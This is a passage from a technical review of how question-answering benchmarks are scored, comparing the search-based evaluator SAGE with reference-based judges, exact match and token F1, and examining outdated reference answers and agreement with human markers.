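### Similar totals can hide opposite verdicts

Even when the search step is small, RefGPT and SAGE can disagree about individual answers. When GPT-3.5 marked its own AmbigQA answers with SAGE, it accepted 64% of them, and RefGPT accepted 67%. These scores are only 3 points apart, but the two evaluators agreed on just 80% of the 300 answers and gave opposite verdicts on the other 60 or so.

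The direction of these disagreements follows from the same three numbers. Let a be the share that SAGE accepts, b the share that RefGPT accepts, and d the share with opposite verdicts. Then:

accepted only by SAGE = (d + a − b) / 2

accepted only by RefGPT = (d − a + b) / 2

With a = 0.64, b = 0.67 and d = 0.20, SAGE alone accepted about 25 answers and RefGPT alone accepted about 35. Most of these disagreements cancel out, so the totals differ by about 10 answers.

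The disagreement is even clearer on HotpotQA when GPT-3.5 marked its own answers. SAGE and RefGPT each accepted 50% of the answers but agreed on only 70%. About 90 answers got opposite verdicts, with about 45 accepted only by SAGE and 45 only by RefGPT. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa is only 0.40.

The same calculation works for the averages over all candidates and judges. The figures are percentages of all answers.

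| Benchmark | Opposite verdicts | Accepted only by SAGE | Accepted only by RefGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 19.6 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| FreshQA | 20.2 | 11.9 | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA | 25.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| NQ-Open | 29.0 | 21.0 | 8.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.3 | 9.5 | 6.8 |

On HotpotQA, the average scores differ by less than a point, but a quarter of the answers got opposite verdicts. On NQ-Open, SAGE accepted and RefGPT rejected 21% of the answers, far more than on any other benchmark. The reverse was about as common as on FreshQA, so the 13-point search step comes from the answers that only SAGE accepted. Some of those answers must be right and some wrong, but the totals don't show which.

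### Why matching token F1 proves little

Badshah and colleagues also point out that SAGE's scores are close to token F1. In the AmbigQA example, SAGE accepted 64% of GPT-3.5's answers, and average token F1 was 63%. But average token F1 measures word overlap with the reference answers, not the share of answers that are right, so the close scores don't show that the two methods found the same number of right answers.

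Half of GPT-3.5's AmbigQA answers matched a reference exactly and so had a token F1 of 1. The other half averaged 0.27, making the overall average 0.63. That 0.27 could come from right answers with extra words, wrong answers that share a word with the reference, or both.

Two extreme cases can have the same average token F1. If 40 of a model's 100 answers match the reference exactly and the other 60 are wrong and share no words with it, the average is 0.40 and 40% of the answers are right. If all 100 answers are right but each is a sentence with a token F1 of 0.40, the average is also 0.40.

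The appendix of *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) has an example of how much answer length can affect token F1. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long series of conversations, and changed only the prompt that told the model how to answer. Average token F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. They attribute the whole 34-point difference between the lowest and highest scores to answer length. An evaluator whose score matched token F1 under one of these prompts could be far from it under another.

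In the SAGE results, the match also fails where the search step is largest. On NQ-Open, average token F1 is 51% and the SAGE score is 68%. On TriviaQA, average token F1 is 84%, higher than RefGPT's 81%. No answer can have an F1 above 1, so some of the credit must have gone to answers that RefGPT rejected.

Average scores are sometimes close. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared five ways of giving the same small model retrieved text. Averaged over seven benchmarks, token F1 was within 1.4 points of a reference-based judge's score for all five. This result is specific to that model and its style of answer, and close averages are weak evidence that the two measures credit the same answers.

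### Older evidence on wording

The gap between EM and human marking was large well before SAGE. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues collected answers from 12 models to 301 NQ-Open questions, giving 1,490 different question-answer pairs. Two people marked each pair without knowing whether the answer was a reference, and they could use a search engine. A third person settled their 202 disagreements. These verdicts are therefore closer to a judgment of truth than those of people who mark against a reference.

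The table shows four of the 12 models. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. The researchers tested it with and without 64 example questions and answers in the prompt. EMDR² and DPR are older systems that search Wikipedia and return short answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | EM | Token F1 | Reference-based judge (InstructGPT) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
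| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Without examples, InstructGPT tended to write long statements, and EM missed nearly 59 points' worth of right answers. Adding examples raised EM by 21 points but the human-judged score by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from a change in how the model phrased its answers.

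The judge's 77.1% is higher than the human 71.4% because the judge often wrongly accepted long answers. People rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave without examples, and 47 of these contained unsupported information. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, while GPT-4 accepted 9. GPT-4's lower count is somewhat reassuring about RefGPT, which uses GPT-4, but replacing EM with a judge can add errors as well as remove them.

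#### When wording changes the ranking

Kamalloo and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the models with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.23 for EM, 0.37 for token F1 and 0.75 for the InstructGPT judge.

EM ranked pairs of models differently from people mainly when the two models wrote in different styles. Of the 66 possible pairs among twelve models, EM put 24 in the opposite order from people, and 17 of those included a version of InstructGPT. The other 7 were among the 45 pairs formed by the ten older systems, which all gave short answers.

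#### What exact match was missing

The researchers also sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and EM rejected:

| Reason for the mismatch | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" | 50.3% |
| The question allows a list of answers | The US Postal Service, missing from the stored examples of a government monopoly | 20.6% |
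| More or less precise | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" | 15.0% |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | "Mestizos", where the stored answer for Mexico's largest ethnic group was "K'iche" | 14% |

In the few remaining cases, numbers were written in different forms. Differences in words and precision made up about 65% of the cases, and these are differences of wording in a fairly strict sense. In most of the other 35%, the reference answer was incomplete or wrong, or the question could be read in more than one way.

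The two judges recovered about as many answers as this split would suggest. Of the 493 right answers that EM missed, InstructGPT still missed 149 and GPT-4 missed 137. Both recovered most of the answers that differed in words or precision, but they did worse on lists and hardly better than EM on ambiguous questions and wrong references. Comparing meanings therefore still missed more than a quarter of these answers, even on a benchmark where wording was the main problem.

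These figures are a rough check on SAGE's large search step on NQ-Open. People accepted 137 answers that GPT-4 had rejected as a reference-based judge, or about 9% of the 1,490. SAGE accepted 21% that RefGPT had rejected. The samples and candidates differ, and the references were older by the time of the SAGE study, so the percentages need not match. Still, SAGE's percentage is more than twice as high. Incomplete references probably explain a good part of the 13 points, but some of it is likely leniency.

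#### A test without changing answers

In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) removed almost all outdated references from the comparison. They took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ), the source of NQ-Open, and deleted those whose answers change over time or were obviously wrong. This removed 590 of 3,610 NQ questions and 62 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. People then marked the answers of five systems against the remaining references, a few of which had factual errors. The resulting dataset is called EVOUNA.

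For language models, their string comparison was also more generous than EM, because they counted any answer that contained a reference answer as correct. They used ordinary EM only for DPR + FiD, an older system that gives short answers.

| System | NQ, string match | NQ, people | TriviaQA, string match | TriviaQA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
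| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

String matching was still 10 to 17 points too low on NQ and 7 to 8 points too low on TriviaQA. This gap comes from differences such as "September 8, 2010" for "8 September 2010", and from other names for the same thing. Outdated references cannot explain it, and neither can answers written as full sentences, because an answer could contain any number of extra words and still match.

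In this table, which uses Wang and colleagues' figures, string matching and people rank the systems in the same order on TriviaQA. On NQ, the only change is that DPR + FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 swap places. Wang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that string matching ranks the systems very differently from people. A later table in the paper gives different human scores, including 63.0% instead of 73.0% for ChatGPT-3.5 on NQ. With those scores, the NQ rankings differ more, but the TriviaQA rankings still match.

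The reference-based judge in this study, an early GPT-3.5 model, marked Bing Chat's answers correctly 69.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for string matching. It ranked Bing Chat last on NQ, although people ranked Bing Chat first or second, depending on the table. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra information and unusual formatting in these answers caused the judge's errors. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 80.4%.

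#### Questions with the answer in the passage

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 4,193 extractive questions from four benchmarks. Extractive questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Because a fact in a passage cannot go out of date, differences in wording should account for most of the gap. Two of the researchers then marked a sample of the answers. They started with 200 questions but discarded 39 because the reference answer was wrong, which left 1,288 answers to 161 questions.

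The correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. On HotpotQA, one of the four benchmarks, Mixtral 8x7B scored 84.6% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.8% with that judge, compared with 7.1% and 54.0% under EM. The gap between the models grew from 8 points to 47 under EM, largely because Mixtral's answers rarely had the same form as the references. The wording step in the SAGE study was only 17 points on HotpotQA, probably because its candidates had to finish with a short answer.

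The judge was too lenient about occupations, where its correlation with human marking fell to 0.35, although this figure comes from only 72 answers. One question asked which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, and the reference answer was "actor". A model listed five professions, including actor. The judge accepted the list, but the human marker did not. For dates and numbers, the correlation was 0.90 or higher.

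#### Rankings in recent studies

More recent papers fit the same pattern. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested five methods with the same model. A reference-based judge scored each method 8.6 to 9.7 points higher than EM did, and the ranking did not change. EM had rejected "International Whaling Commission", for example, because the reference was "The International Whaling Commission or IWC". *A²Search* (2025), which trains models to find several valid answers to one question, also reached much the same conclusions with EM as with a judge.

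*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) compared six quite different systems that store and retrieve information from long conversations, and found that token F1 and a judge ranked them differently. A researcher can often use EM to pick the better of two versions of one model if both answer in the same style. The score will still be too low, and it is a poor basis for comparing a terse model with a verbose one.

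## How much of the gap comes from reference answers that are out of date?

SAGE accepted about 13 percentage points more of the NQ-Open answers than RefGPT did, and outdated references may be one reason. How much of the gap they explain depends on how many answers have changed since the references were written and how often the candidate model gives the new answer.

### Correct at what date?

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, define the answer to a question relative to a context, such as the date on which someone asks it. Let A(q, t) be the set of correct answers to question q at date t. Then:

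answer y is correct at date t if y is in A(q, t).

A benchmark's reference answer was correct at an earlier date. Comparing a model's answer with it tests whether the model's answer is correct now only if the reference is still correct. If the reference is no longer correct, it is outdated.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give a simple example. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, asks for the most populated country in the world, and its reference is China. By 2025 the correct answer was India. The methods would mark the two answers as follows in 2025:

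| Method | "China" (old) | "India" (current) |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 1 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference-based judge | correct | incorrect |
| Closed-book judge | depends on its training | depends on its training |
| Search-based evaluator | incorrect, if it finds current pages | correct, if it finds current pages |

EM, token F1 and the reference-based judge all misjudge both answers. The closed-book judge could be right or wrong, because most text written before 2023 gives China as the answer.

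Token F1 sometimes gives a current answer partial credit because it happens to share words with the outdated reference. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) lists a HotpotQA question about a city's population, with the reference "7.2 million" and the 2025 answer "7.4 million". The two share the word "million", so token F1 is 0.5, the same score the wrong answer "9 million" would get.

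### Measuring outdated references

Jiang and colleagues looked for outdated references in five benchmarks. Besides SelfAware, TriviaQA and NQ, these were BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The procedure had four steps:

1. **Select the questions.** The language model Qwen2.5-14B labelled each question three times, and the majority label counted. A time-sensitive question had to have a checkable answer that could change.
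2. **Find the current answer.** The system first searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini extracted an answer. If Wikipedia was not enough, the system split the question into two to four smaller ones, searched Google and collected facts. Qwen2.5-14B then decided whether the facts were sufficient or wrote another query, up to a limit of 15 searches.
3. **Collect model answers.** Eight language models answered the questions.
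4. **Compare the answers.** A language model took two answers at a time and decided whether they stated the same fact.

All the searches took place on 18 and 19 July 2025. Wikipedia supplied the answer to only 22.3% of the questions, so most answers came from the longer search. That search works much like SAGE, except that it can stop early and does not use the candidate's answer. The estimate of how many references are outdated therefore shares some weaknesses with a search-based evaluator.

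For each question, let y be the reference, y\* the current answer from the search, and ŷ the model's answer. Let n be the number of time-sensitive questions. Jiang and colleagues define three measures:

Dataset Drift Score = (questions where y ≠ y\*) / n

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (questions where ŷ = y\* and ŷ ≠ y) / n

Temporal Alignment Gap = (questions where ŷ = y\*) / n − (questions where ŷ = y) / n

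The drift score is the share of references that are outdated. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong. The alignment gap is the share of the model's answers that match the current answer minus the share that match the benchmark's reference. Answers that match both cancel out, so the gap equals the misleading rate minus the share of answers that match only the old reference. A positive gap means the outdated references lower the model's score overall.

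The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini. The last column multiplies the misleading rate by the time-sensitive share to show how many points of a whole-benchmark score could be affected.

| Benchmark | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Misleading rate | Points of the whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | 0.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | 2.4 |
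| NQ | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | 4.5 |
| SelfAware | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | 2.5 |

The high drift scores cover only time-sensitive questions, which make up 251 of TriviaQA's 11,313 questions. Across a whole benchmark, outdated references lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 0.4 to 4.5 points. It also gained some points for outdated answers, so its net loss was 0.2 to 3.1 points. Most of the other models had lower misleading rates than GPT-4o-mini, down to 7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ.

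Outdated references can matter more when researchers compare models on changing facts. On the time-sensitive NQ questions, GPT-4o-mini matched the reference answer 23.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 22.6%, so they look about equally good. Against the current answers, they scored 37.0% and 22.7%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher than GPT-4o-mini against the references (40.0% to 35.6%) but lower against the current answers (40.6% to 51.3%). GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage here, because it also extracted the current answers that came from Wikipedia.

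### Are the drift scores right?

Two of the five drift scores are probably wrong.

On NQ, 193 reference answers were outdated (a drift score of 24.19%), and 192 of GPT-4o-mini's answers were current but marked wrong (a misleading rate of 24.06%). For outdated references to account for all 192, GPT-4o-mini would have to know the current answer to all but one of the 193 questions, although it knew the current answer to only 37% of the time-sensitive questions overall.

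The other published figures for GPT-4o-mini also contradict the drift score. Of the 798 time-sensitive NQ questions, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 295 and the reference on 191. Since it matched only the current answer on 192, it matched both on 103 and only the reference on 88. The reference and the current answer must differ on the 280 questions where it matched only one of them, so at least 35% of the references are outdated, not the 24% given by the drift score.

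This calculation assumes that if one answer matches a second, and the second matches a third, then the first also matches the third. Step 4 does not guarantee that. A model that compares two answers at a time might match "2023" with "June 2023", and "June 2023" with "June 28, 2023", but reject "2023" against the full date. Small contradictions are therefore normal. On SelfAware, for example, the same calculation gives at least 29.3%, one point above the published 28.3%. But people found the comparisons 97% accurate, so such inconsistency is unlikely to explain an 11-point difference on NQ.

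The BoolQ score is even harder to believe. If 64% of the reference answers to the yes/no questions were outdated, reversing every reference answer would make the benchmark more accurate. GPT-4o-mini's answers also matched both the reference and the current answer on 273 of the 450 questions (61%), so at most 39% of the references can be outdated.

Yes/no questions also allow a direct estimate. When the reference and the current answer differ, any clear answer matches exactly one of them. The drift score should then equal the misleading rate plus the share of answers that match only the reference. This sum is between 26% and 30% for all eight models, which suggests that the procedure's true result was near 28%.

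The published drift scores for BoolQ (63.78%) and NQ (24.19%) are probably copying mistakes, because they are identical to the shares of current answers that Qwen2.5-14B gave on those benchmarks. The corrected estimates for all five benchmarks range from about 26% to 37%, although the 35% for NQ is only a minimum.

#### Errors in the search

Even a correctly copied drift score includes mistakes by the search system. When the reference is still right and the search returns a wrong answer, the question counts as outdated. Annotators checked 105 retrieved answers and accepted 94 (89.5%). If these errors were equally common on all questions, correcting for them would lower TriviaQA's drift score from 37% to about 30%. Such errors could not explain BoolQ's 64%, because random errors on yes/no questions push the score toward 50%.

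Other parts of the procedure could make the drift score too low. The prompt that asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it had enough facts let it reject facts for their age only if they were more than a decade out of date. This is odd for a system that looks for current answers, and it could hide real changes. The selection step also let in some questions with stable answers. On a sample of 150 questions, Qwen2.5-14B selected every time-sensitive one, but about one in six of its selections was not time-sensitive.

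Zhang and Choi asked crowdworkers to write timelines of answers to NQ-Open questions, using Wikipedia as of February 2021. Of 476 time-dependent questions, 209 (44%) had a new answer since 2018, the year Zhang and Choi give for the collection of NQ. The sample favoured questions with answers in tables, so the percentage may not apply to all of NQ. Still, it fits a drift score of 35% or more by 2025 much better than one of 24%.

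### How much of SAGE's gap this explains

Estimates of how many questions are time-sensitive also vary. Jiang and colleagues found 10% in NQ and 2% in TriviaQA. Pletenev and colleagues trained a classifier to detect such questions and, using 500 questions from each dataset, found 18% in NQ, 10% in HotpotQA and 6% in TriviaQA. Zhang and Choi estimated that about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions depend on time or place. Wang and colleagues removed 16% of their NQ questions because the answers had changed or were obviously wrong. A reasonable range for NQ is therefore 10% to 18%.

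GPT-4o-mini was also a candidate in the SAGE study, which allows a rough estimate of the effect of outdated references. Its alignment gap on time-sensitive NQ questions was 13 points. If those questions make up 10% to 18% of the benchmark, outdated references lowered its overall score by 1.3 to 2.3 points. SAGE's average score for GPT-4o-mini on NQ-Open was about 12 points higher than RefGPT's, so outdated references would explain between a tenth and a fifth of the difference.

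The individual verdicts also suggest that outdated references explain only a small part of the gap. GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that conflicted with the reference on 24% of the time-sensitive questions, or 2.5% to 4.3% of all NQ questions. On average, SAGE alone accepted 21% of the NQ-Open answers, so most of these disagreements must have another cause, such as an incomplete reference list or a lenient verdict.

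The calculation is limited by the SAGE study's small sample of 300 NQ-Open questions, whose references may have aged differently from those in the full NQ set. GPT-3.5 is an older model and probably knew fewer recent answers, so outdated references probably affected its score less. But they would have to be several times as common as estimated to account for most of the 13 points.

### Keeping the references current

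Correcting a benchmark fixes the problem only temporarily. One NQ question is which city will host the next Winter Olympics. The reference answer is Beijing, and Pletenev and colleagues gave Milan as the 2025 answer. The Milan Games took place in February 2026, so that correction is now outdated too.

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced FreshQA as a benchmark with regularly revised references. It has 600 questions, divided equally into four types:

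- never-changing questions, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping
- slow-changing questions, with answers that typically change over several years
- fast-changing questions, with answers that typically change within a year
- false-premise questions, such as when the UK adopted the euro

Each question came with an expected date for its next review. The researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, because nobody could keep those references current by hand. They also asked other researchers to use the latest version of the question set as soon as possible after its release. Only half of the original questions had answers that people expected to change.

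FreshQA has two marking rules. Relaxed marking looks at the main answer and forgives minor errors in the rest. Strict marking requires every claim to be true and up to date. Vu and colleagues give these examples, among others:

| Question and correct answer | Model's answer | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of United Nations members: 193 | 193, as of September 2021 | correct | incorrect |
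| First footballer with 100 international goals: Ali Daei | Ali Daei, as of September 2021 | correct | correct |
| Latest Formula 1 champion: Max Verstappen | Verstappen, with false details about his career | correct | incorrect |
| Number of books by Colleen Hoover: 25 | over 20 | incorrect | incorrect |

The first two answers include a warning that the model's knowledge ends in 2021. Strict marking rejects the number of UN members because it could have changed since then. It accepts Ali Daei because no later event can change who was first. The mark therefore depends on whether the fact can change, as well as whether the answer is right.

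In April 2023, the best score on FreshQA was 46.4% under relaxed marking and 32.0% under strict marking. SAGE seems closer to the relaxed rule, since it accepted the answer about the two tennis players despite the wrong birth year.

Vu and colleagues also built FreshEval, a reference-based judge that receives the list of valid answers. On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with human markers 96.5% of the time under relaxed marking and 96% under strict. Two human markers agreed with each other 99% and 96% of the time, respectively. Adding search results to the judge's prompt did not improve its agreement with people. A reference-based judge may therefore gain little from searching when its references are current.

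#### New questions every week

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, replaced the questions instead of revising the answers. Every Saturday, they published about 30 questions from the news quizzes of CNN, *The Week* and *USA Today*. Models could submit answers until the next set appeared. The references were therefore new when the models answered, although about 12% of the questions did not need recent information.

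Up-to-date reference answers do not remove scoring errors caused by wording. Kasai and colleagues still used EM and token F1 to score free-text answers. Over a year and 1,470 questions, their best system, OpenAI's GPT-3 with Google search, scored 34.6% under EM and 45.3% under token F1. When the questions were multiple choice, it chose the right option 66.5% of the time. Multiple choice is easier, so wording does not explain the whole difference, but EM still rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, as it does on older benchmarks.

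Answers can go out of date within a week. The system's accuracy stayed high or improved when it searched within about 24 hours of the questions' release, but fell substantially when it searched later. Kasai and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing gap between the question date and the search date. A search-based evaluator could have the same problem if it searches long after the candidate answered.

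#### Other ways to handle dates

Revising references takes continual human work, as *OKBench* (2025) also notes of FreshQA. Another option is to keep the old reference and judge answers as of a set date. In *CRAG* (2024), annotators based each reference on the time of a recorded web search. A question about tonight's basketball game then has one correct answer, as long as the candidate and the evaluator both use that date.

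*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) pairs each question with a program instead of a stored answer. When run, the program converts words such as "yesterday" into dates, opens a website and extracts the current answer. The reference is then as current as the website, although a change to the page could break the program.

Researchers can also remove time-sensitive questions. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, used human annotators to keep only those with stable answers. Pletenev and colleagues recommend using a classifier to do this, though theirs made some mistakes, such as labelling the number of works by Stephen King as a stable fact. Filtering makes stored references less likely to go out of date, but the score no longer measures whether a model knows facts that change.

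### Why SAGE's FreshQA result is a weak test

The SAGE study used FreshQA references from 18 December 2024, and Badshah and colleagues posted their preprint in April 2025. Most of the references were therefore probably no more than four months old when SAGE searched the web, so few had time to go out of date.

Some reference answers went out of date quickly. One question the researchers discuss is "Where is EMNLP this year?", about a conference on language technology. On 18 December 2024, the correct answer was Miami. Two weeks later it was Suzhou, the answer that SAGE found in 2025. A candidate that answered "Miami" in 2025 would match a reference that was correct in December 2024, but would be wrong on the day of marking.

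The age of the candidate models matters even more. All three came out before December 2024 and answered without searching. If the correct answer changed after the references were written, they could give the new one only by a lucky guess or because it had also been correct earlier. A FreshQA reference that expired in early 2025 could therefore make RefGPT accept an old answer that SAGE rejected, but it could hardly ever make RefGPT reject a current one.

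Outdated references should therefore have made SAGE's FreshQA scores lower than RefGPT's, but SAGE's scores were about 4 points higher on average. The difference must come from something else, such as incomplete references, lenient verdicts or chance. Outdated references could help explain the 8% of answers that only RefGPT accepted, but not the 12% that only SAGE accepted.

NQ-Open is different because its references are several years older than the candidates. A model trained in 2023 can give the new answer to a question whose answer changed in 2020, and SAGE can accept it when RefGPT does not. Researchers could run the same test on FreshQA with an old release and a newer candidate. They could mark one set of answers against the old references, the current references and the web on the same day. The difference between the old-reference and current-reference scores would show how much of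 the gap comes from outdated references.

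## Does agreement with human markers show which score is right?

When two methods score the same answers differently, one way to find out which is right is to have people mark them too. Badshah and colleagues did this for AmbigQA and HotpotQA, and they base their main claims about SAGE on the results. Three graduate researchers marked 1,800 answers, 300 from each of the three candidates on each benchmark, and the majority vote became the human verdict. The markers agreed with each other 97% to 98% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two markers, was 0.95 to 0.98.

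The table shows Cohen's kappa between each method and the human majority. Token F1 has a cut-off of 0.5. The closed-book column gives the lowest and highest values among the three judges.

| Candidate | Benchmark | EM | Token F1 | RefGPT | Closed-book | SAGE, GPT-3.5 | SAGE, GPT-4o-mini | SAGE, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AmbigQA | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.23–0.58 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
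| GPT-4o-mini | AmbigQA | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.24–0.57 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gemini | AmbigQA | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.20–0.35 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.16–0.35 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.17–0.38 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemini | HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.17–0.27 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Closed-book judges did worst, with a kappa below 0.40 in 16 of 18 cases. Search raised agreement for every combination of judge, candidate and benchmark, which is good evidence that a judge with no reference answer should use search.

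SAGE compares much less favourably with reference-based methods. RefGPT agreed with people more than SAGE did in 14 of the 18 cases, including all nine on HotpotQA. Both averaged 0.72 on AmbigQA, but on HotpotQA SAGE averaged 0.59, below RefGPT at 0.81 and even token F1 at 0.69. For GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers, EM agreed with people more than SAGE did, whichever of its three judges SAGE used. The paper's conclusion that SAGE consistently outperforms string comparison therefore does not hold on HotpotQA.

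On HotpotQA, token F1 agrees with human markers more than SAGE does, and RefGPT agrees with them more than either. Whether that makes them better choices than SAGE depends on what the human verdicts measure.

### How the markers reached their verdicts

The markers saw the question, the reference answers and a candidate's answer, but not the model's name. They marked an answer correct if it had the same core meaning as at least one reference and contained no factual errors. They could use a search engine when unsure, but the guidelines made the references the "primary benchmark for correctness". They discussed uncertain cases until they reached a consensus.

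This procedure makes high agreement likely whether or not the references are right. Three people who compare an answer with the same outdated reference will usually reach the same wrong verdict. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 among its three annotators. Because they had seen the same references as the automatic judges, the paper treats this agreement as evidence that the labels are consistent but does not assume that they are correct.

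By contrast, the markers in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, who were also authors of the paper, could search but saw only the question and the answer. The first two markers disagreed on 13.6% of the NQ-Open answers, with a kappa of 0.73. Most disagreements involved questions that were ambiguous, had many possible answers, or depended on the date, such as one about the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*.

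The same researchers also marked 1,872 answers to questions from CuratedTREC, an older benchmark whose creators had removed ambiguous and outdated questions. The markers disagreed on only 8.0% of these answers, and kappa was 0.84. This suggests that some of the disagreement on NQ-Open probably came from the questions themselves. Giving markers a reference answer can hide that kind of disagreement because it leads them all to read the question the same way.

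A published SAGE case shows why it matters who decides what counts as an error. The question asks which star of the TV series *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. The candidate answered Sarah Michelle Gellar, and SAGE marked this incorrect because it found that the answer was Laurie Metcalf. SAGE was right, but Badshah and colleagues list its verdict as a false negative, meaning the human majority had accepted the candidate's answer. Either the markers accepted a wrong answer or the researchers misclassified the case.

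The other question asks who first communicated by wireless telegraphy. SAGE rejected Guglielmo Marconi after finding reports of earlier demonstrations, including one by Jagadish Chandra Bose in 1895. The researchers also count this as a SAGE error, although the evidence partly supports the rejection. They sorted 90 of 100 disagreements between SAGE and the human majority into five categories, all of them SAGE errors rather than mistaken human verdicts.

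### How a correct evaluator loses agreement

Suppose a candidate answers 100 questions and 20 of the references are outdated. On the other 80 questions, 50 answers are right and 30 are wrong. On the 20 with outdated references, 12 answers give the old fact and 8 give the current one. A person marks strictly by the references, and a search-based evaluator makes no mistakes at all:

| | Evaluator: correct | Evaluator: incorrect | Total |
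|---|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Person: incorrect | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The evaluator and the human markers agree on 80 of the 100 answers. Chance agreement is 0.62 × 0.58 + 0.38 × 0.42 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. The evaluator is right on the 20 answers where they disagree, as it rejects 12 outdated answers and accepts 8 current ones. A judge that simply followed the references would have a kappa of 1 but would mark those 20 answers incorrectly.

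The real effect of outdated references is probably smaller. On the time-sensitive NQ questions that Jiang and colleagues studied, 35% of GPT-4o-mini's answers matched either the reference or the current answer, but not both. If 10% to 18% of all questions are time-sensitive, this affects 3.5% to 6.3% of verdicts. When a marker accepts about half of the answers, each percentage point of disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.02, so outdated references would lower a perfect evaluator's kappa by roughly 0.07 to 0.13. HotpotQA probably has no more time-sensitive questions than NQ, so outdated references explain only a small part of SAGE's low agreement there.

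Incomplete and incorrect references could matter more. The human verdicts in the EVOUNA dataset depend on references, as SAGE's do. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check 400 EVOUNA answers against the facts without seeing the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA are correct, and that about 4% of those marked correct are incorrect.

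If a set of human labels had those error rates and accepted half of the answers, then of every 100 answers, 15 would be right but rejected and 2 would be wrong but accepted. A perfect fact-checker would agree with the labels on the other 83 and have a kappa of only 0.66, not far above SAGE's HotpotQA average of 0.59. EVOUNA does not include HotpotQA, though, so the calculation shows only that label errors could account for much of the shortfall.

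#### What supports the SAGE study

Badshah and colleagues can reasonably reply that their markers were free to look things up and that AmbigQA and HotpotQA mostly ask about stable facts. The markers' labels should usually be right when the stored answer is right and complete.

The design also favours the reference-based methods, because they see the same references as the human markers. Since SAGE doesn't see them, its high agreement with the markers on AmbigQA is more impressive than the same figure would be for RefGPT. On GPT-4o-mini's answers, SAGE reached 0.91 with each of two judges, while RefGPT reached 0.70. If 30% of the human rejections there had been wrong, two judges that search the web could hardly have agreed with the labels so closely. The markers probably went beyond the references in some cases, or understood them better than GPT-4 did.

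The study therefore supports using SAGE on questions like those in AmbigQA, at least with a good judge. But it gives much weaker evidence about the answers on which SAGE and the references conflict, which are the ones that matter for comparing the two methods.

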